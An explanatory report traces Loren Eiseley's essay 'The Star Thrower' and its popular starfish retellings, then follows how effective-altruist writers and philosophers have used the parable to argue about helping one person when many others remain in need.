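# The starfish thrower parable and its use in effective-altruist debates

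## Where does the starfish story come from, and how was it changed?

The starfish thrower parable is a short inspirational tale about a person who rescues stranded starfish one at a time. In the usual telling, an older man walking on a beach after a storm sees a child or a young woman picking up starfish and throwing them into the sea. He asks why. The thrower explains that the tide is going out and the starfish will die if they stay on the sand. The man answers that there are starfish along miles of beach, so the thrower cannot possibly make a difference. The thrower picks up another starfish, throws it past the breaking waves and says, "It made a difference to that one." This report calls the man's claim that throwing back one starfish is pointless because thousands remain "the objection", and the thrower's answer, in any of its wordings, "the reply".

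The parable comes from Loren Eiseley's *The Star Thrower* (1969), a much longer and stranger essay in his book *The Unexpected Universe*. Eiseley (1907–1977) was an American anthropologist at the University of Pennsylvania who wrote about nature and evolution for general readers. The popular version is, as the fiction writer Alexander Wales puts it in *Unused Starfish Facts*, "a very loose adaptation" of the essay.

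Effective altruism is the project of finding and acting on the ways of helping others that do the most good, and the movement around that project. Its supporters compare acts of help by how much good each one does. In the parable, one starfish is rescued and thousands are not, which raises two questions that concern them. One is whether a benefit to one individual is worth any less because others go without, and the other is whether a person who can save only some should care how many. Few effective-altruist writers mention the story by name, though Wales allowed his own longer version to appear on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Most of the relevant argument is about the attitude the story expresses.

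### The essay

Eiseley wrote the essay in the first person. The narrator is staying at a seaside resort he calls Costabel, sleepless and in despair. He describes himself as an empty skull with a single eye that turns like the beam of a lighthouse. The eye sees everything without pity, because pity would require hope. He says some people think this is the scientific view of the world, but he does not know whether they are right.

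After storms, collectors come out on the beach before dawn with flashlights, racing one another for starfish and living shells. The resort hotels provide outdoor kettles for boiling the shells clean with the animals still inside. On the morning after one storm, the narrator walks past the collectors and finds a small dead octopus with sand in its eyes. Beyond a headland he sees a man who seems to be standing at the foot of a rainbow. The man stoops and throws something over the surf.

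Their conversation takes up less than a page. A starfish has pushed itself up on its arms to keep its body clear of the mud. The narrator remarks that it is still alive. The man agrees and throws it out to sea, saying, "It may live if the offshore pull is strong enough." The narrator, embarrassed, asks whether the man collects. The man says he collects only like this, and only the living. He adds that starfish throw well and that one can help them. The narrator replies that he gave up collecting long ago and that "Death is the only successful collector." Then he nods and walks away.

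The narrator looks back and sees the man throw again, and for a moment his posture seems godlike. He immediately reminds himself that the thrower is a man, who cannot keep up with the death on every beach in the world. On his way back, the narrator makes himself look straight at the steaming kettles, and then he lies down in his room.

Most of the essay follows the narrator's thoughts in that room. He has learned from evolution that every living form, including his own, is a stage on the way to another. He turns to Darwin, who held that natural selection never modifies one species purely for the benefit of another. If any part of a species had arisen for the exclusive good of a different one, Darwin wrote, "it would annihilate my theory." Eiseley grants that the evidence for Darwin's view is powerful, but adds that biologists no longer regard famine, war and death as the only means by which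 living things improve. He complains that the public has come to accept the picture of life as pure selfishness as the true image of man.

While he thinks, the narrator feels another eye watching him from the shadows. At first it is something blind under a web of algae, then it becomes the eye of the dead octopus, then that of a beaten animal from his childhood, and finally his mother's. Years earlier, in the attic of the empty family house, he had found a satchel she had left for him. It held a photograph of her, aged about six, clinging to her older sister on a porch in Dyersville, Iowa. She was deaf and lived her whole life close to mental breakdown, and he sees the beginning of it in the child's face. Under her gaze he whispers that he does love the world, and loves its small creatures and its failures most. Saying so feels like giving up his scientific heritage.

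Eiseley then reconciles love with science, calling "a joining" what he first took for a break in nature. The struggle for existence produced human beings, and one of them has reached out in pity to an animal of another species that can do nothing for him in return. Eiseley describes the act as "an assertion of value arisen from the domain of absolute zero", meaning that natural processes without concern for anyone produced a creature that has it. The thrower matters so much to him because he is evidence that kindness can extend past the limits that Darwin's account of nature seemed to set for it.

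The narrator returns to the beach, finds the man, and silently picks up a living starfish and throws it. Then he says, "I understand. Call me another thrower." He reflects that the man is no longer alone and that others will come after the two of them. They throw side by side, and the narrator imagines some greater thrower casting real stars at the edge of space. He believes they are trying to save men as well as starfish. Nothing suggests they clear the beach, and he knows the gas flames under the kettles will burn again that night.

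### The essay and the parable compared

Nobody in the essay voices the objection aloud. The narrator comes nearest with his remark about death as a collector, and he admits only later that he had thought the man mad and his acts "a folly". His doubt also differs from the one in the parable. The bystander in the popular version objects that there are too many starfish for one person to save, a problem that more helpers would largely solve. Eiseley's narrator is thinking of death, which will eventually take the rescued starfish too, however many people help.

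Nobody gives the reply in Eiseley's version either. His thrower never claims to have made a difference; he says that the starfish may live, on a condition he cannot control. In the parable, the rescue has already succeeded. The parable's thrower is also usually a child or a young adult, while Eiseley's is a grown man with a "worn face". Eiseley's thrower cares about results, since he throws back only the living and watches the pull of the water, but he doesn't explain why his work is worth doing. The narrator has to find a reason for himself, and it concerns the place of pity in nature. The benefit to a particular starfish, which is all the reply mentions, plays a small part in that reason.

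Most retellings also leave out the collectors and the moment when the narrator joins the thrower. In December 2000, an unnamed compiler surveyed versions from more than 170 websites for a set of pages called *The Pilfered Parable*. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Essential Elements of "The Star Thrower"*, the collectors appear in only six of those versions, mostly in sermons, and the narrator joins the thrower in only 17, at most one in ten. The proportions are rough because they come from one person's search of the early internet, but the pattern is hardly in doubt. Without the collectors, the thrower's opposite is a passer-by who does nothing and has an argument for it, rather than someone who kills animals for souvenirs.

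### The retellings

No one knows who first wrote the objection and the reply. The earliest retelling with a firm date appears to be in *Night Light*, a book of bedtime meditations by the self-help author Amy Dean. The bookseller World of Books, in *Books by Amy E. Dean*, says the book was first published in 1986 and has sold over half a million copies. The exchange was certainly in print by 1991, when Dan Millman used it without credit in his novel *Sacred Journey of the Peaceful Warrior*. In the novel, a spiritual seeker asks his teacher how throwing back each starfish can make any difference when there are so many, and she replies, "It makes a difference to this one."

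The story then reached a much wider audience through an article in *Reader's Digest* in 1991 and the first *Chicken Soup for the Soul* in 1993, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Variations of "The Star Thrower"*. Jack Canfield and Mark Hansen edited *Chicken Soup*, a best-selling collection of uplifting stories, and did not credit Eiseley. In their version, which an online magazine for child and youth care workers reprinted in 2002 as *One at a time*, "a friend of ours" meets a local man throwing starfish on a deserted Mexican beach at sunset. *The Pilfered Parable* suggests that Canfield and Hansen had heard the story without its source and added the Mexican setting themselves. Of the 31 websites with the Mexican version listed in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Characteristics of Different Versions of "The Star Thrower"*, only 17 named *Chicken Soup*, and one named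 Eiseley.

The futurist and speaker Joel Barker did credit Eiseley. The sales consultant Sue Barrett quotes his version at length in *Seeing with New Eyes*. Barker's hero is a wise man "much like Eiseley himself", who mistakes a young man on the shore for a dancer. The wise man raises the objection, hears the reply, and walks home upset and without an answer. The image of the young man troubles him all day, and the next morning he returns and spends the morning throwing starfish. Of the well-known retellings, this one keeps the most of the essay's plot, including the retreat, the unhappy hours indoors and the return. But Barker changed what happens indoors. His wise man realises that the youth has chosen to act in the universe instead of observing it, and the moral is that everyone has the gift of making a difference. Barker refers to the twenty-first century as still to come, so he probably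 composed his version before 2001.

Other tellers changed the story to suit their audiences. One moved the scene to a pet shop in a mall, where an animal rescue worker gives the thrower's reply about one dog after another. A songwriter had a boy go home from the beach and befriend a neighbour he had thought crazy. In 2006 the story became a children's book, *Sara and the Starfish*, told partly from the starfish's point of view. By then the characters varied so much that the community-service educator Keith Morton, in *Starfish Hurling and Community Service*, could present the story as a form with blanks to fill in, with the thrower usually young and the questioner usually old.

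Charities also took up the story, and some named themselves after it. South African friends living in London founded the Starfish Greathearts Foundation in 2001 to help children orphaned by HIV/AIDS. The growing number of orphans had disheartened them, much as the objection in the parable describes, and the foundation's *About Us* page explains that the story inspired them to begin with one child at a time. Starfish Project, also named after the story, has a boy answer "I made a difference to that one!", a change of pronoun that shifts the emphasis from the animal's rescue to the rescuer's achievement. The animal-protection group Kerulos, in *Star Thrower*, went back to Eiseley's own text, including the moment when the narrator joins in.

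### Common errors

Writers often date the essay to 1978, though it had been in print for nine years by then. In Guideposts, *'The Star Thrower' and the Difference You Can Make* gives the 1978 date and also turns the thrower into a small boy. The mistake about the date probably comes from a posthumous collection of Eiseley's work, also called *The Star Thrower*, which the Library of America dates to June 1978. Kirkus Reviews' description of the collection's title piece mentions the greedy shell collectors and the man who throws living starfish back, but no exchange about making a difference.

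A more misleading error is to print the popular dialogue as Eiseley's own words. The World Ocean Observatory's *Loren Eiseley, Nature Writer* includes a version of the objection and the reply, with a boy as the thrower, among excerpts from his books. All-Creatures.org posted *A Single Starfish* under his name in 1999, though it tells a different story, in which an old man thinks of putting some starfish back, decides he cannot help them all, and walks on before he meets the child. Starfish Greathearts credits the tale to a "Karen Eiseley". Even the careful compiler at Nebraska thought that young throwers brought the popular versions close to the original, but the thrower in Eiseley's essay has a worn face.

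### How the story ends

Many versions end with the thrower's reply, so the reader never learns whether the bystander changed his mind. The American Spectator's *My Starfish Story*, an opinion column, contrasts Eiseley's stark, Darwinian beach scene with its "sentimental successor" on the inspirational-speech circuit. This contrast fits the first meeting better than the end of the essay, where, as the column also relates, the scientist declares his love for the world and joins the thrower.

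Some retellers restored a second thrower. In Phil Rogers's *The Star Thrower*, written for the College of Idaho, the bystander is a professor and the thrower a student. The professor joins her, and the two save starfish "one at a time". In a very similar text, which a South African charity called Starfish was using in April 2003, others soon join the first two, and they save every starfish on the beach. Eiseley's narrator had hoped only that others would follow. The happier ending proves the bystander wrong because all the starfish are saved, whereas the thrower's reply defends saving one even if all the others die.

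## Does helping one matter when thousands remain?

The benefit to a rescued starfish doesn't depend on how many others are stranded. One starfish is a tenth of the total when 10 are stranded and a ten-thousandth when 10,000 are, but in both cases the rescued starfish lives instead of drying out on the sand. The bystander in the parable is right that the share saved is close to zero, but wrong to conclude from this that the good done is close to zero.

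The mistake in the bystander's reasoning is easier to see with more throwers. Suppose 10,000 people come to a beach where 10,000 starfish are stranded, and each person throws one back. Together they save every starfish, but by the bystander's reasoning they have all wasted the morning, because each person saved only a ten-thousandth of the total.

The argument holds only if the value of saving one starfish doesn't depend on how many are stranded. Someone might object instead that the next tide will strand the same starfish again. That would mean saving it has little value, but the objection would apply equally if only one starfish had washed up. The thrower's reply addresses only the objection that thousands remain, so it leaves open whether throwing starfish is the best way to spend a morning.

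### The drop in the ocean

Effective altruists usually make this argument about money, and their best-known example comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009, revised 2019), he asks readers to imagine walking to work past a shallow pond in which a toddler is drowning. Wading in is safe, but it will ruin the rescuer's new shoes and make them late. Almost everyone says they would save the child. Singer then points out that people in rich countries can save a child's life by giving a fairly small sum to an effective charity, and asks whether those who spend the money on things they don't need are leaving a child to die.

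In Singer's pond example, only one child is drowning, so the rescue solves the whole problem. A donor faces a much larger problem. Singer cites an estimate that 5.4 million children under five died in 2017. People tell him that aid is "drops in the ocean", meaning that the need will look just as vast after they give as before. Singer answers that a donation helps particular people, families or even villages, and that being unable to help everyone else doesn't make that good any smaller. The starfish thrower makes the same point, though Singer doesn't mention the parable here.

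Holly Morgan, a former executive director of The Life You Can Save, the charity named after Singer's book, tells the starfish story. In the charity's blog series *Making a Difference 101*, she distinguishes the absolute difference a person makes from the difference relative to the size of the problem, and argues that only the absolute difference matters. She writes that saving a child from malaria is just as important whether there are 0, 10 or 1,000 other children she can't save. She calls the tendency to focus on the relative difference "futility bias" and thinks it leads some people to give up on helping and others to pick a smaller problem, where they do less good but feel that they have done more. She guesses that this is why many donors prefer small charities, but gives no evidence. Singer suspects something similar of a wealthy businessman who says that he can't change the world but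 tries to improve his own corner of it. Singer remarks that the businessman can't really change Newark, New Jersey, either, but can help a larger proportion of its poor.

Morgan says there is "no better story" than the starfish parable to make her point. In her version, the thrower answers, "I made a difference to that one." In the next post, Morgan adds that a person makes a difference only by doing something that would not have happened otherwise, a condition the parable assumes. If a second thrower had been about to pick up the same starfish, the first would have added little.

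The posts are undated. A later post cites Singer's TED talk, which the charity evaluator GiveWell (2013) described that June as a subject of recent discussion, so Morgan probably wrote the series in 2013 or afterwards.

Sean King, then a student of philosophy and anthropology, made the same argument on the same blog. The Life You Can Save's *Just Give! It's Not about Changing the World* opens with the size of the problem, including 870 million people without enough to eat. King concedes that an individual donation can't make a difference on this scale unless most of the well-off start giving too. But he argues that people confuse scale with impact, seeing the hundreds of thousands they can't save and overlooking the one they can. He says that even proof that poverty was unsolvable would be no reason to stop giving. He then brings in the thrower, calling the parable "a tired story" but still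 relying on it. The post is also undated, but King counts the poor by the World Bank's line of $1.25 a day, which the Bank replaced in 2015, so he probably wrote it before then or not long after.

Charles Bresler, who co-founded The Life You Can Save with Singer, told the story on the charity's blog in about 2018 to explain why he and his wife had put up its first money. Elsewhere, he and others argue that helping one person matters without using the story. *Can one person really make a difference?* (2022), a post from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, changes Singer's pond so that many children are drowning and the passer-by can save only one. The post argues that anyone who would still wade in already agrees that saving one makes a difference. The organisation's more recent email, *Does donating actually make a difference?*, replaces the pond with a burning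 building, with other buildings on fire elsewhere. The email also claims that the bigger the bucket, the more vital every drop becomes, which goes too far, because if the value of helping one person doesn't fall as the number in need grows, it doesn't rise either.

Several of these writers ask the reader to imagine being the parent. Morgan asks, "What if your daughter was the 'drop in the ocean'?" and Bresler, in *Myth #08*, asks whether a parent would refuse treatment for a dying child because it would not save all the others. This shows well that v is large and that N is irrelevant to it, since a parent cares about the one child and not about the share. It doesn't show that a stranger has as much reason to help as the parent does, which needs a separate argument.

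### Do people think like the bystander?

Singer supports his diagnosis with a study that the psychologist Paul Slovic co-wrote. The researchers asked people how willing they were to send aid that would save 1,500 refugees at risk in a camp in Rwanda. People were more willing when told that 3,000 refugees were at risk than when told that 10,000 were. Singer doesn't report the size of the difference. Psychologists call this pattern proportion dominance, the tendency to judge a rescue by the share of those at risk whom it saves rather than the number. It can lead people to favor saving fewer lives. According to Singer, people give more support to saving 80% of 100 people than to saving 20% of 1,000, although the first option saves 80 people and the second saves 200.

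*Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) summarises similar results from two experiments published in 1997. Jenni and Loewenstein found that people rated a programme that would save two lives a year more highly when four people were at risk than when 1,700 were. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people were less likely to send clean water to a refugee camp of 250,000 than to one of 11,000, even though it would save 4,500 lives in either camp.

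These people may not have believed that a life counts for less in a big camp. In a later experiment, Slovic and others found that people gave more support to an airport-safety measure expected to save 98% of 150 lives than to one expected to save 150 lives, although the second saves more. Slovic's group suggests that few people can tell whether 150 is a lot, whereas 98% is obviously close to everything. When Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues had people compare programmes directly, the number of lives saved came to matter more than the proportion. So at least some people who judge like the bystander do so because they have nothing to compare the number with.

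Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether knowing about people they couldn't help would discourage donors, even when there were very few such people. They coined the word pseudoinefficacy for feeling less good about helping some people because one cannot help others. In their first experiment, 94 students at Göteborg University received 70 Swedish kronor and a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Forty-three students read about one hungry child, either a girl called Rokia or a boy called Moussa. The other 51 read about both children and learned that their money would go to only one of them. The first group was willing to give 26.5 kronor on average, and the second 20.2.

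The students also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely their donation was to make a real difference, which is the question closest to the bystander's objection. The two groups' averages, 2.4 and 2.1, did not differ significantly. The second group gave less and felt less positive about giving, but the experiment is weak evidence that they thought their help was useless.

Those students also didn't know which child they would be helping, which might have been enough to put them off, so the second experiment specified the child. The researchers showed some of 104 students a picture of a girl called Nayani and showed others a picture of her with six more children, making clear that a donation could help only Nayani. The students rated how much "warm glow", the good feeling that comes from helping, they would get from donating, on a scale from 0 to 7. The average was 3.3 when Nayani was shown alone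 and 2.5 when she was shown with the other six.

In a larger online experiment, 543 Americans rated the warm glow they would expect from helping, on a scale from 0 to 100. For helping one child, the average was 54.9 when there was no other child, 50.8 when there was one other whom the donor couldn't help, and 47.1 when there were six. The decline was steady but modest compared with the spread of individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 33 points. The pattern did not hold for people who could help two children. Those who saw a third child left out gave an average rating of 60.4, compared with 55.8 for those who did not, though the difference was not significant. A small drop appeared only when the same people rated every scenario.

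Next the researchers had 143 students in a classroom and 48 in a laboratory rate four scenarios in a fixed order: helping six children with one left out, two with one left out, one with one left out, and finally one child alone. Both groups rated helping the lone child highest, even above helping six. Any attentive student could see that the last two scenarios involved the same amount of help, but ratings still rose sharply when the other child was no longer mentioned.

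The last two experiments suggest a cause. In one, with 148 students, the researchers replaced the six unreachable children with six neutral shapes, and warm glow did not fall significantly. In the other, with 104 students, they used unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark, and warm glow fell about as much as it had with the children. The pictures had nothing to do with the share of children saved, so bad feelings from an unrelated source seem to have spilled over into how the students felt about helping.

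Pseudoinefficacy therefore differs from the bystander's objection. The bystander gives a reason that someone can show him is a bad one, whereas many of the participants may have felt discouraged without ever having that reason. The paper also gives stronger evidence about how helping feels than about whether people help, because only its first experiment asked about donations. The same team's earlier paper, *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (Vastfjall, Slovic and Mayorga, 2014), suggests that the link between feeling and helping varies. Some people felt less good and helped less, while others felt bad about the children they couldn't reach and became more determined to help the ones they could.

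Västfjäll and colleagues end by suggesting remedies, including the starfish story, which they quote as a possible lesson in efficacy. (They take the objection and the reply to be Eiseley's own words, a common error.) Another remedy is to add a second child to Singer's pond, too far away to reach, and ask whether this should make anyone less eager to save the nearer one. They tested neither idea. They also liken pseudoinefficacy to a visual illusion, which can persist after a person knows that it is one, and this gives some reason to doubt that the remedies would work. Arithmetic of Compassion, a website about this research, nevertheless advises readers on its *Take Action* page to remember that "even partial solutions save whole lives". The advice is a sound answer to the objection, whether or not it reduces the feeling of inefficacy.

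### When nobody can point to "that one"

The thrower can point to the starfish that benefits. A donor who pays for a mosquito net can be nearly as specific, because some child will sleep under it, but can't say that this child would otherwise have died. Giving What We Can cites a GiveWell estimate of about $5,000 per life saved, which is the price of a great many nets. Still, each net protects someone. The thrower's reply, that the help mattered to this one, is harder to use when many people pool their help and it spreads so thinly that no single contribution seems to do anything for anyone.

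The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in 1984, and Barnett's *No Free Lunch* discusses a version of it by Julia Nefsky. Ten thousand men in a desert are in agony from thirst. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart to be shared equally among the men. If everyone pours, each man gets a pint. But one person's pint, divided by 10,000, gives each man only about one extra drop, which seems too little to change how thirsty he feels. The bystander has a better argument here than on the beach, because he can say that the pint helps none of the men, not just too small a share of them. The person pouring can't give the starfish thrower's answer that it made a difference to that one.

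Some philosophers, including Nefsky, are willing to grant the bystander's premise that a single pint changes nothing, and look for another reason to pour it in. Barnett argues that the premise is false. He asks us to suppose that one drop more or less never makes anyone's thirst better or worse, and then to imagine a staircase with 10,000 steps. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the one on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Each step has one traveller, and all of them suffer from thirst in exactly the same way. The traveller at the bottom proposes that she move to the top while everyone else moves down a step.

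Each of the others would lose one drop, which by the premise makes none of them worse off. She would gain 9,999 drops and suffer much less, so the move should reduce the total suffering on the staircase. But afterwards there is still one identical traveller on every step, with the same canteens, so the total can't have changed. The premise leads to a contradiction, so a single drop must be able to affect someone's suffering. Barnett sets aside whether the person would notice the difference.

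The staircase shows only that some drops matter. A man who already has half a pint might get no relief from one more. But the relief that the other travellers lose, at one drop each, must add up to the relief that the first one gains, so each drop is worth on average about a ten-thousandth of a pint's relief. A person who pours a pint into the cart gives a drop to each of 10,000 men. If she doesn't know how much water they already have, she can expect to do about as much good in total as she would by giving the whole pint to one of them. This last step relies on aggregation, the adding up of benefits to different individuals, which the thrower's reply on the beach did not need.

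## If each one matters, should we save as many as possible?

The thrower's reply can mean either that any help is enough or that each starfish counts. On the first reading, a person can rescue whichever starfish is nearest without asking whether the same effort could save more. The second reading gives her a reason to ask, because if one rescue matters to one starfish, ten rescues matter to ten. Only the second reading supports the way effective altruists make choices, which is to give outcomes more weight when they affect more individuals.

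The story appeals to people who look after individual animals. Sentient Sanctuary's *What We Do* retells it to explain a 48-acre refuge in Virginia for chickens, goats, donkeys and llamas, which the founders call "our way of saving starfish, one at a time". The thrower's reply, that it matters to this one, applies equally to a donkey given a safe home. But the story doesn't help a donor judge whether the same money would spare more animals elsewhere. The founders seem to care about that question too, since they also run a think tank and say that they "look for levers", hoping that a tiny change will sometimes have a big effect.

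### The cost of throwing alone

Suppose a woman can throw 100 starfish an hour and has three hours before the thousands still on the sand die. Working alone, she saves 300. If she instead spends the first hour fetching nine helpers who throw as fast as she does and would otherwise have stayed at home, the ten of them save 2,000 in the remaining two hours.

The reply is true of every starfish saved under either plan, so it gives her no reason to prefer one plan to the other. Opportunity cost, the good that the same time or money would have done in its best other use, does give her a reason. If her best alternative is to fetch help, saving 300 starfish alone has an opportunity cost of 2,000. Even one helper would justify the trip, since two people throwing for two hours save 400.

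She may doubt that anyone will come. If nobody does, she loses an hour and saves only 200 starfish. If she has a probability p of bringing back all nine helpers and otherwise brings back none, she can expect to save 2,000p + 200(1 − p) starfish. This is more than 300 whenever p is above 1/18, or about 6%. Keith Morton, the community-service educator, also says that organised volunteers could clear the beach.

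Effective altruists think donors often face choices this lopsided. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, cite estimates that surgery can reverse a severe visual impairment for $1,000, while training one guide dog costs up to $50,000. They and their colleagues also asked experts how many times more lives the most effective global poverty charities save per dollar than the average one. The experts' average answer was 100, while the typical layperson guessed between 1.5 and 2.

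The researchers then asked people to divide $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. Only 37% gave everything to the better charity, compared with 56% of those who had first learned of the experts' estimate. The other 44% of this informed group still gave some of the money to a charity they had just read did about a hundredth as much good with it.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, has criticised the attitude that "every little bit helps". He argues that if some solutions achieve 100 times more than others for the same effort, people should look for those. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Todd and disagrees with him. It questions whether a good result can be credited to one person when so many others contribute. It also warns that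 talk of enormous differences may discourage people from teaching, nursing or voting. A later note softens some of its conclusions.

The point about credit is fair, and the nine helpers may deserve as much credit as the woman on the beach. But she doesn't need to settle that to compare how many starfish will live if she fetches the helpers with how many will live if she doesn't.

Todd criticised an attitude and didn't mention the starfish. No effective altruist appears to have criticised the parable by name for making people content with saving a few. When Wales's version appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wrote that they begin and end their class on economics for effective altruists with the story.

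Another reader of the same post objected that starfish eat shellfish. By his estimate, a starfish eats about 18,000 in a ten-year life, so a girl who rescues one halfway through condemns about 9,000 shellfish to a slow death, and he asked whether she was a hero or a villain. Wales had the same doubt while researching the story and asked, "What are you maximizing, starfish throwing girl?" A third reader replied that mussels and clams have no brain and probably feel nothing. If they do suffer, though, saving 2,000 starfish may be worse than saving 300, so anyone who wants to save as many as possible has to count all the animals affected.

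### Birds in oil

People can picture one starfish in the thrower's hand, but not 2,000. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value a benefit about equally whether it reaches few or many, and effective altruists often illustrate it with a survey about birds. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Exxon expected officials to put a price on the damage by asking the public what they would pay to prevent it. The company hired economists to investigate whether such surveys give valid answers.

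In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), an essay that made the study well known among effective altruists. The group asked about 200,000 birds offered only 10% more than the group asked about 2,000.

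Yudkowsky gives two possible explanations. People may picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and the picture is the same however many birds there are. Or they may be paying for the feeling of having done their duty, which costs the same whatever the size of the problem.

Exxon paid for the study while facing a claim for damages, although Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, writes that the company did not influence the topics or the conduct of the research. The survey's wording is a more serious problem. As the economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994, it also gave the share of the bird population that would die, as much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2%. Anyone who went by those shares would have seen all three losses as small. Their answers would then be another case of proportion dominance, and weak evidence of how people respond to numbers alone.

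One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the way the question is posed leads people to offer similar amounts however many birds are at stake. Someone who would pay $100 to save 10 swans can't pay $1,000,000 to save 100,000, however much they think the swans are worth. They may also expect others to contribute and offer only a fair share. Limited budgets are a good reason not to expect an average of $8,000 for the largest group of birds, but they don't explain as well why the average hardly moved from $80.

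Other surveys have found that people respond to scale, but much too weakly. In one that Yudkowsky cites, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death from drinking water raised what people would pay only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. The economist Richard Carson reviewed tests of this kind in 1997 and found that most detected some sensitivity to scale.

Real donations can also be out of proportion to the number of people affected. Schubert and Caviola compare two disasters in 2010, one in Haiti that affected about 3 million people and one in Pakistan that affected about 20 million. Donors gave $3.1 billion for Haiti and $2.1 billion for Pakistan, or roughly $1,000 per person affected in Haiti and $100 in Pakistan. Schubert and Caviola acknowledge that the gap could have other causes, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

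### Multiplying instead of feeling

If our feelings don't grow with the number in need, one remedy is to rely on arithmetic. The best-known statement of this view among effective altruists is Nate Soares's *On Caring* (2014). Soares says his "care-o-meter", his inner sense of how much something matters, stops rising beyond about 150 people. He thinks admired altruists have the same faulty care-o-meter as everyone else but have learned not to trust it.

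His main example closely resembles the parable, though he doesn't mention it. A student called Daniel imagines walking along a beach after an oil spill, where volunteers are washing birds and cannot get to them all. A young bird flops at his feet, and Daniel decides that saving it would be worth three minutes of his time, or $3. Then he multiplies by the thousands of birds in the spill and finds that he ought to care about them enough to give two months' hard work or $50,000. At $3 each, that implies nearly 17,000 birds.

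Unlike the thrower, who answers the objection by picking up another starfish, Daniel doesn't go on to wash birds. The same multiplication applies to hunger, disease and war, and he concludes that even three minutes per bird would be better spent elsewhere. Soares's point is that Daniel has limited money and other uses of it matter more, not that a bird isn't worth $3.

The blogger Scott Alexander put the same thought more briefly when he wrote that "a million is made out of a million ones". He was explaining why a single child's story from the war in Gaza had moved him more than thousands of other deaths there, and why he didn't think his judgement should follow his feelings. His phrase is close to the thrower's reply because it describes a large number as many individuals who each matter as much as "that one".

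### Some children in each country

Many people resist this arithmetic when it means leaving a whole group without help. In 2016 Mark Goldring, then chief executive of the charity Oxfam GB, told the magazine *Third Sector* that Oxfam should not apply effective altruism to all its programmes. Sending a child to school costs much more in South Sudan than in Bangladesh, but he said that working only where schooling is cheap would abandon the South Sudanese children.

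The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks Goldring has this backwards. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), he supposes that the money to educate 100 children in South Sudan could instead educate another 1,000 in Bangladesh. If a charity can't afford both, choosing South Sudan leaves 900 more children without schooling than choosing Bangladesh. It is no comfort to the 1,000 that the charity has already helped other children in Bangladesh. Chappell suspects that helping a few people in every group lets donors feel they have helped everyone.

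This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that each country should get a share. But Goldring also said that Oxfam might exclude the people who most need its help, and a person can care about that without caring how aid is divided between countries. If the South Sudanese children are worse off, perhaps a year of school for one of them should count for more. It would have to count for more than ten times as much to justify choosing 100 children over 1,000. Someone who accepts that weighting is still adding up benefits to individuals, and would choose the Bangladeshi children if there were enough of them.

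Chappell also allows that the first few educated people in a country may contribute an unusual amount to its development. In that case the South Sudanese programme might do more good overall, and effective altruists should prefer it.

He doesn't think people always have a duty to do the most good they can. A donor who gives to an excellent cause has done something praiseworthy, and others generally shouldn't blame her for not choosing a better one, even though that would have been preferable. On this view, the thrower who saves 300 starfish deserves admiration but also had good reason to fetch help.

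### Do numbers count at all?

So far the argument has assumed that saving more individuals is better. The philosopher John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines having a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. If he had no special tie to any of the six, Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an even chance of living.

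One of Taurek's reasons is that a loss is always a loss to someone. Each of the five stands to lose only his own life, so Taurek sees more people facing the same loss on their side, but no greater loss. He also considers a case in which the drug belongs to the one who needs all of it. That man could surely keep it to save himself. Taurek thinks this would be hard to explain if the death of five people were simply worse than the death of one.

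Taurek can fully accept the thrower's reply. The rescue made a difference to that starfish, and another rescue would make a difference to another. But he rejects aggregation, so he won't add the two benefits together. He could still advise the woman on the beach to fetch her helpers if the 2,000 starfish included all 300 she would have saved alone, because her choice would then be better for many and worse for none. They disagree only if some of the 300 would die while she was away.

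Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that a man may be allowed to put his own life first even when the result is worse overall, so the fact that he may keep his drug doesn't show that five deaths are no worse than one. A stranger with nothing at stake can't appeal to that permission. Parfit also denied that counting people means overlooking them as individuals: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

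That sentence is the shortest statement of the scale-sensitive reading of the starfish story, but it may not persuade Taurek, who also counts each person equally, by giving each the same chance. T. M. Scanlon later offered a stronger challenge to his view. If one person is in danger on each side, tossing a coin seems fair. If four more people are in danger on one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, she does exactly what she would have done without them, and each of the four can complain that their life made no difference to her decision.

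Chappell doubts that equal chances should matter much in charity. He asks why, if chance makes a choice fair, it isn't enough that luck already decided which children would be cheap to help. A defender of the coin toss could answer that this luck has already gone against the children in South Sudan, and a toss would give them a chance they now lack. But it would also carry a 50% chance of educating 900 fewer children.

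### Wanting to be the one who helps

The woman who fetches nine helpers throws 200 starfish herself instead of 300. If she mainly wants to have saved starfish with her own hands, she should stay and throw. The line "I made a difference," which appears in some retellings, fits that wish better than the usual reply, "It made a difference to that one."

In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue that this desire can conflict with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. In one case, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a drowning child, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta wants to be the one who does, so she jumps in first. She may be able to say truthfully that she saved the child, but she made the rescue worse than it would have been without her.

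In a talk about the paper, Greaves gives an example closer to the animal sanctuary. An animal lover could work in a shelter, or take a job in a bank and donate enough of her salary to pay three shelter workers. The bank job would help more animals, even though she wouldn't work with them directly.

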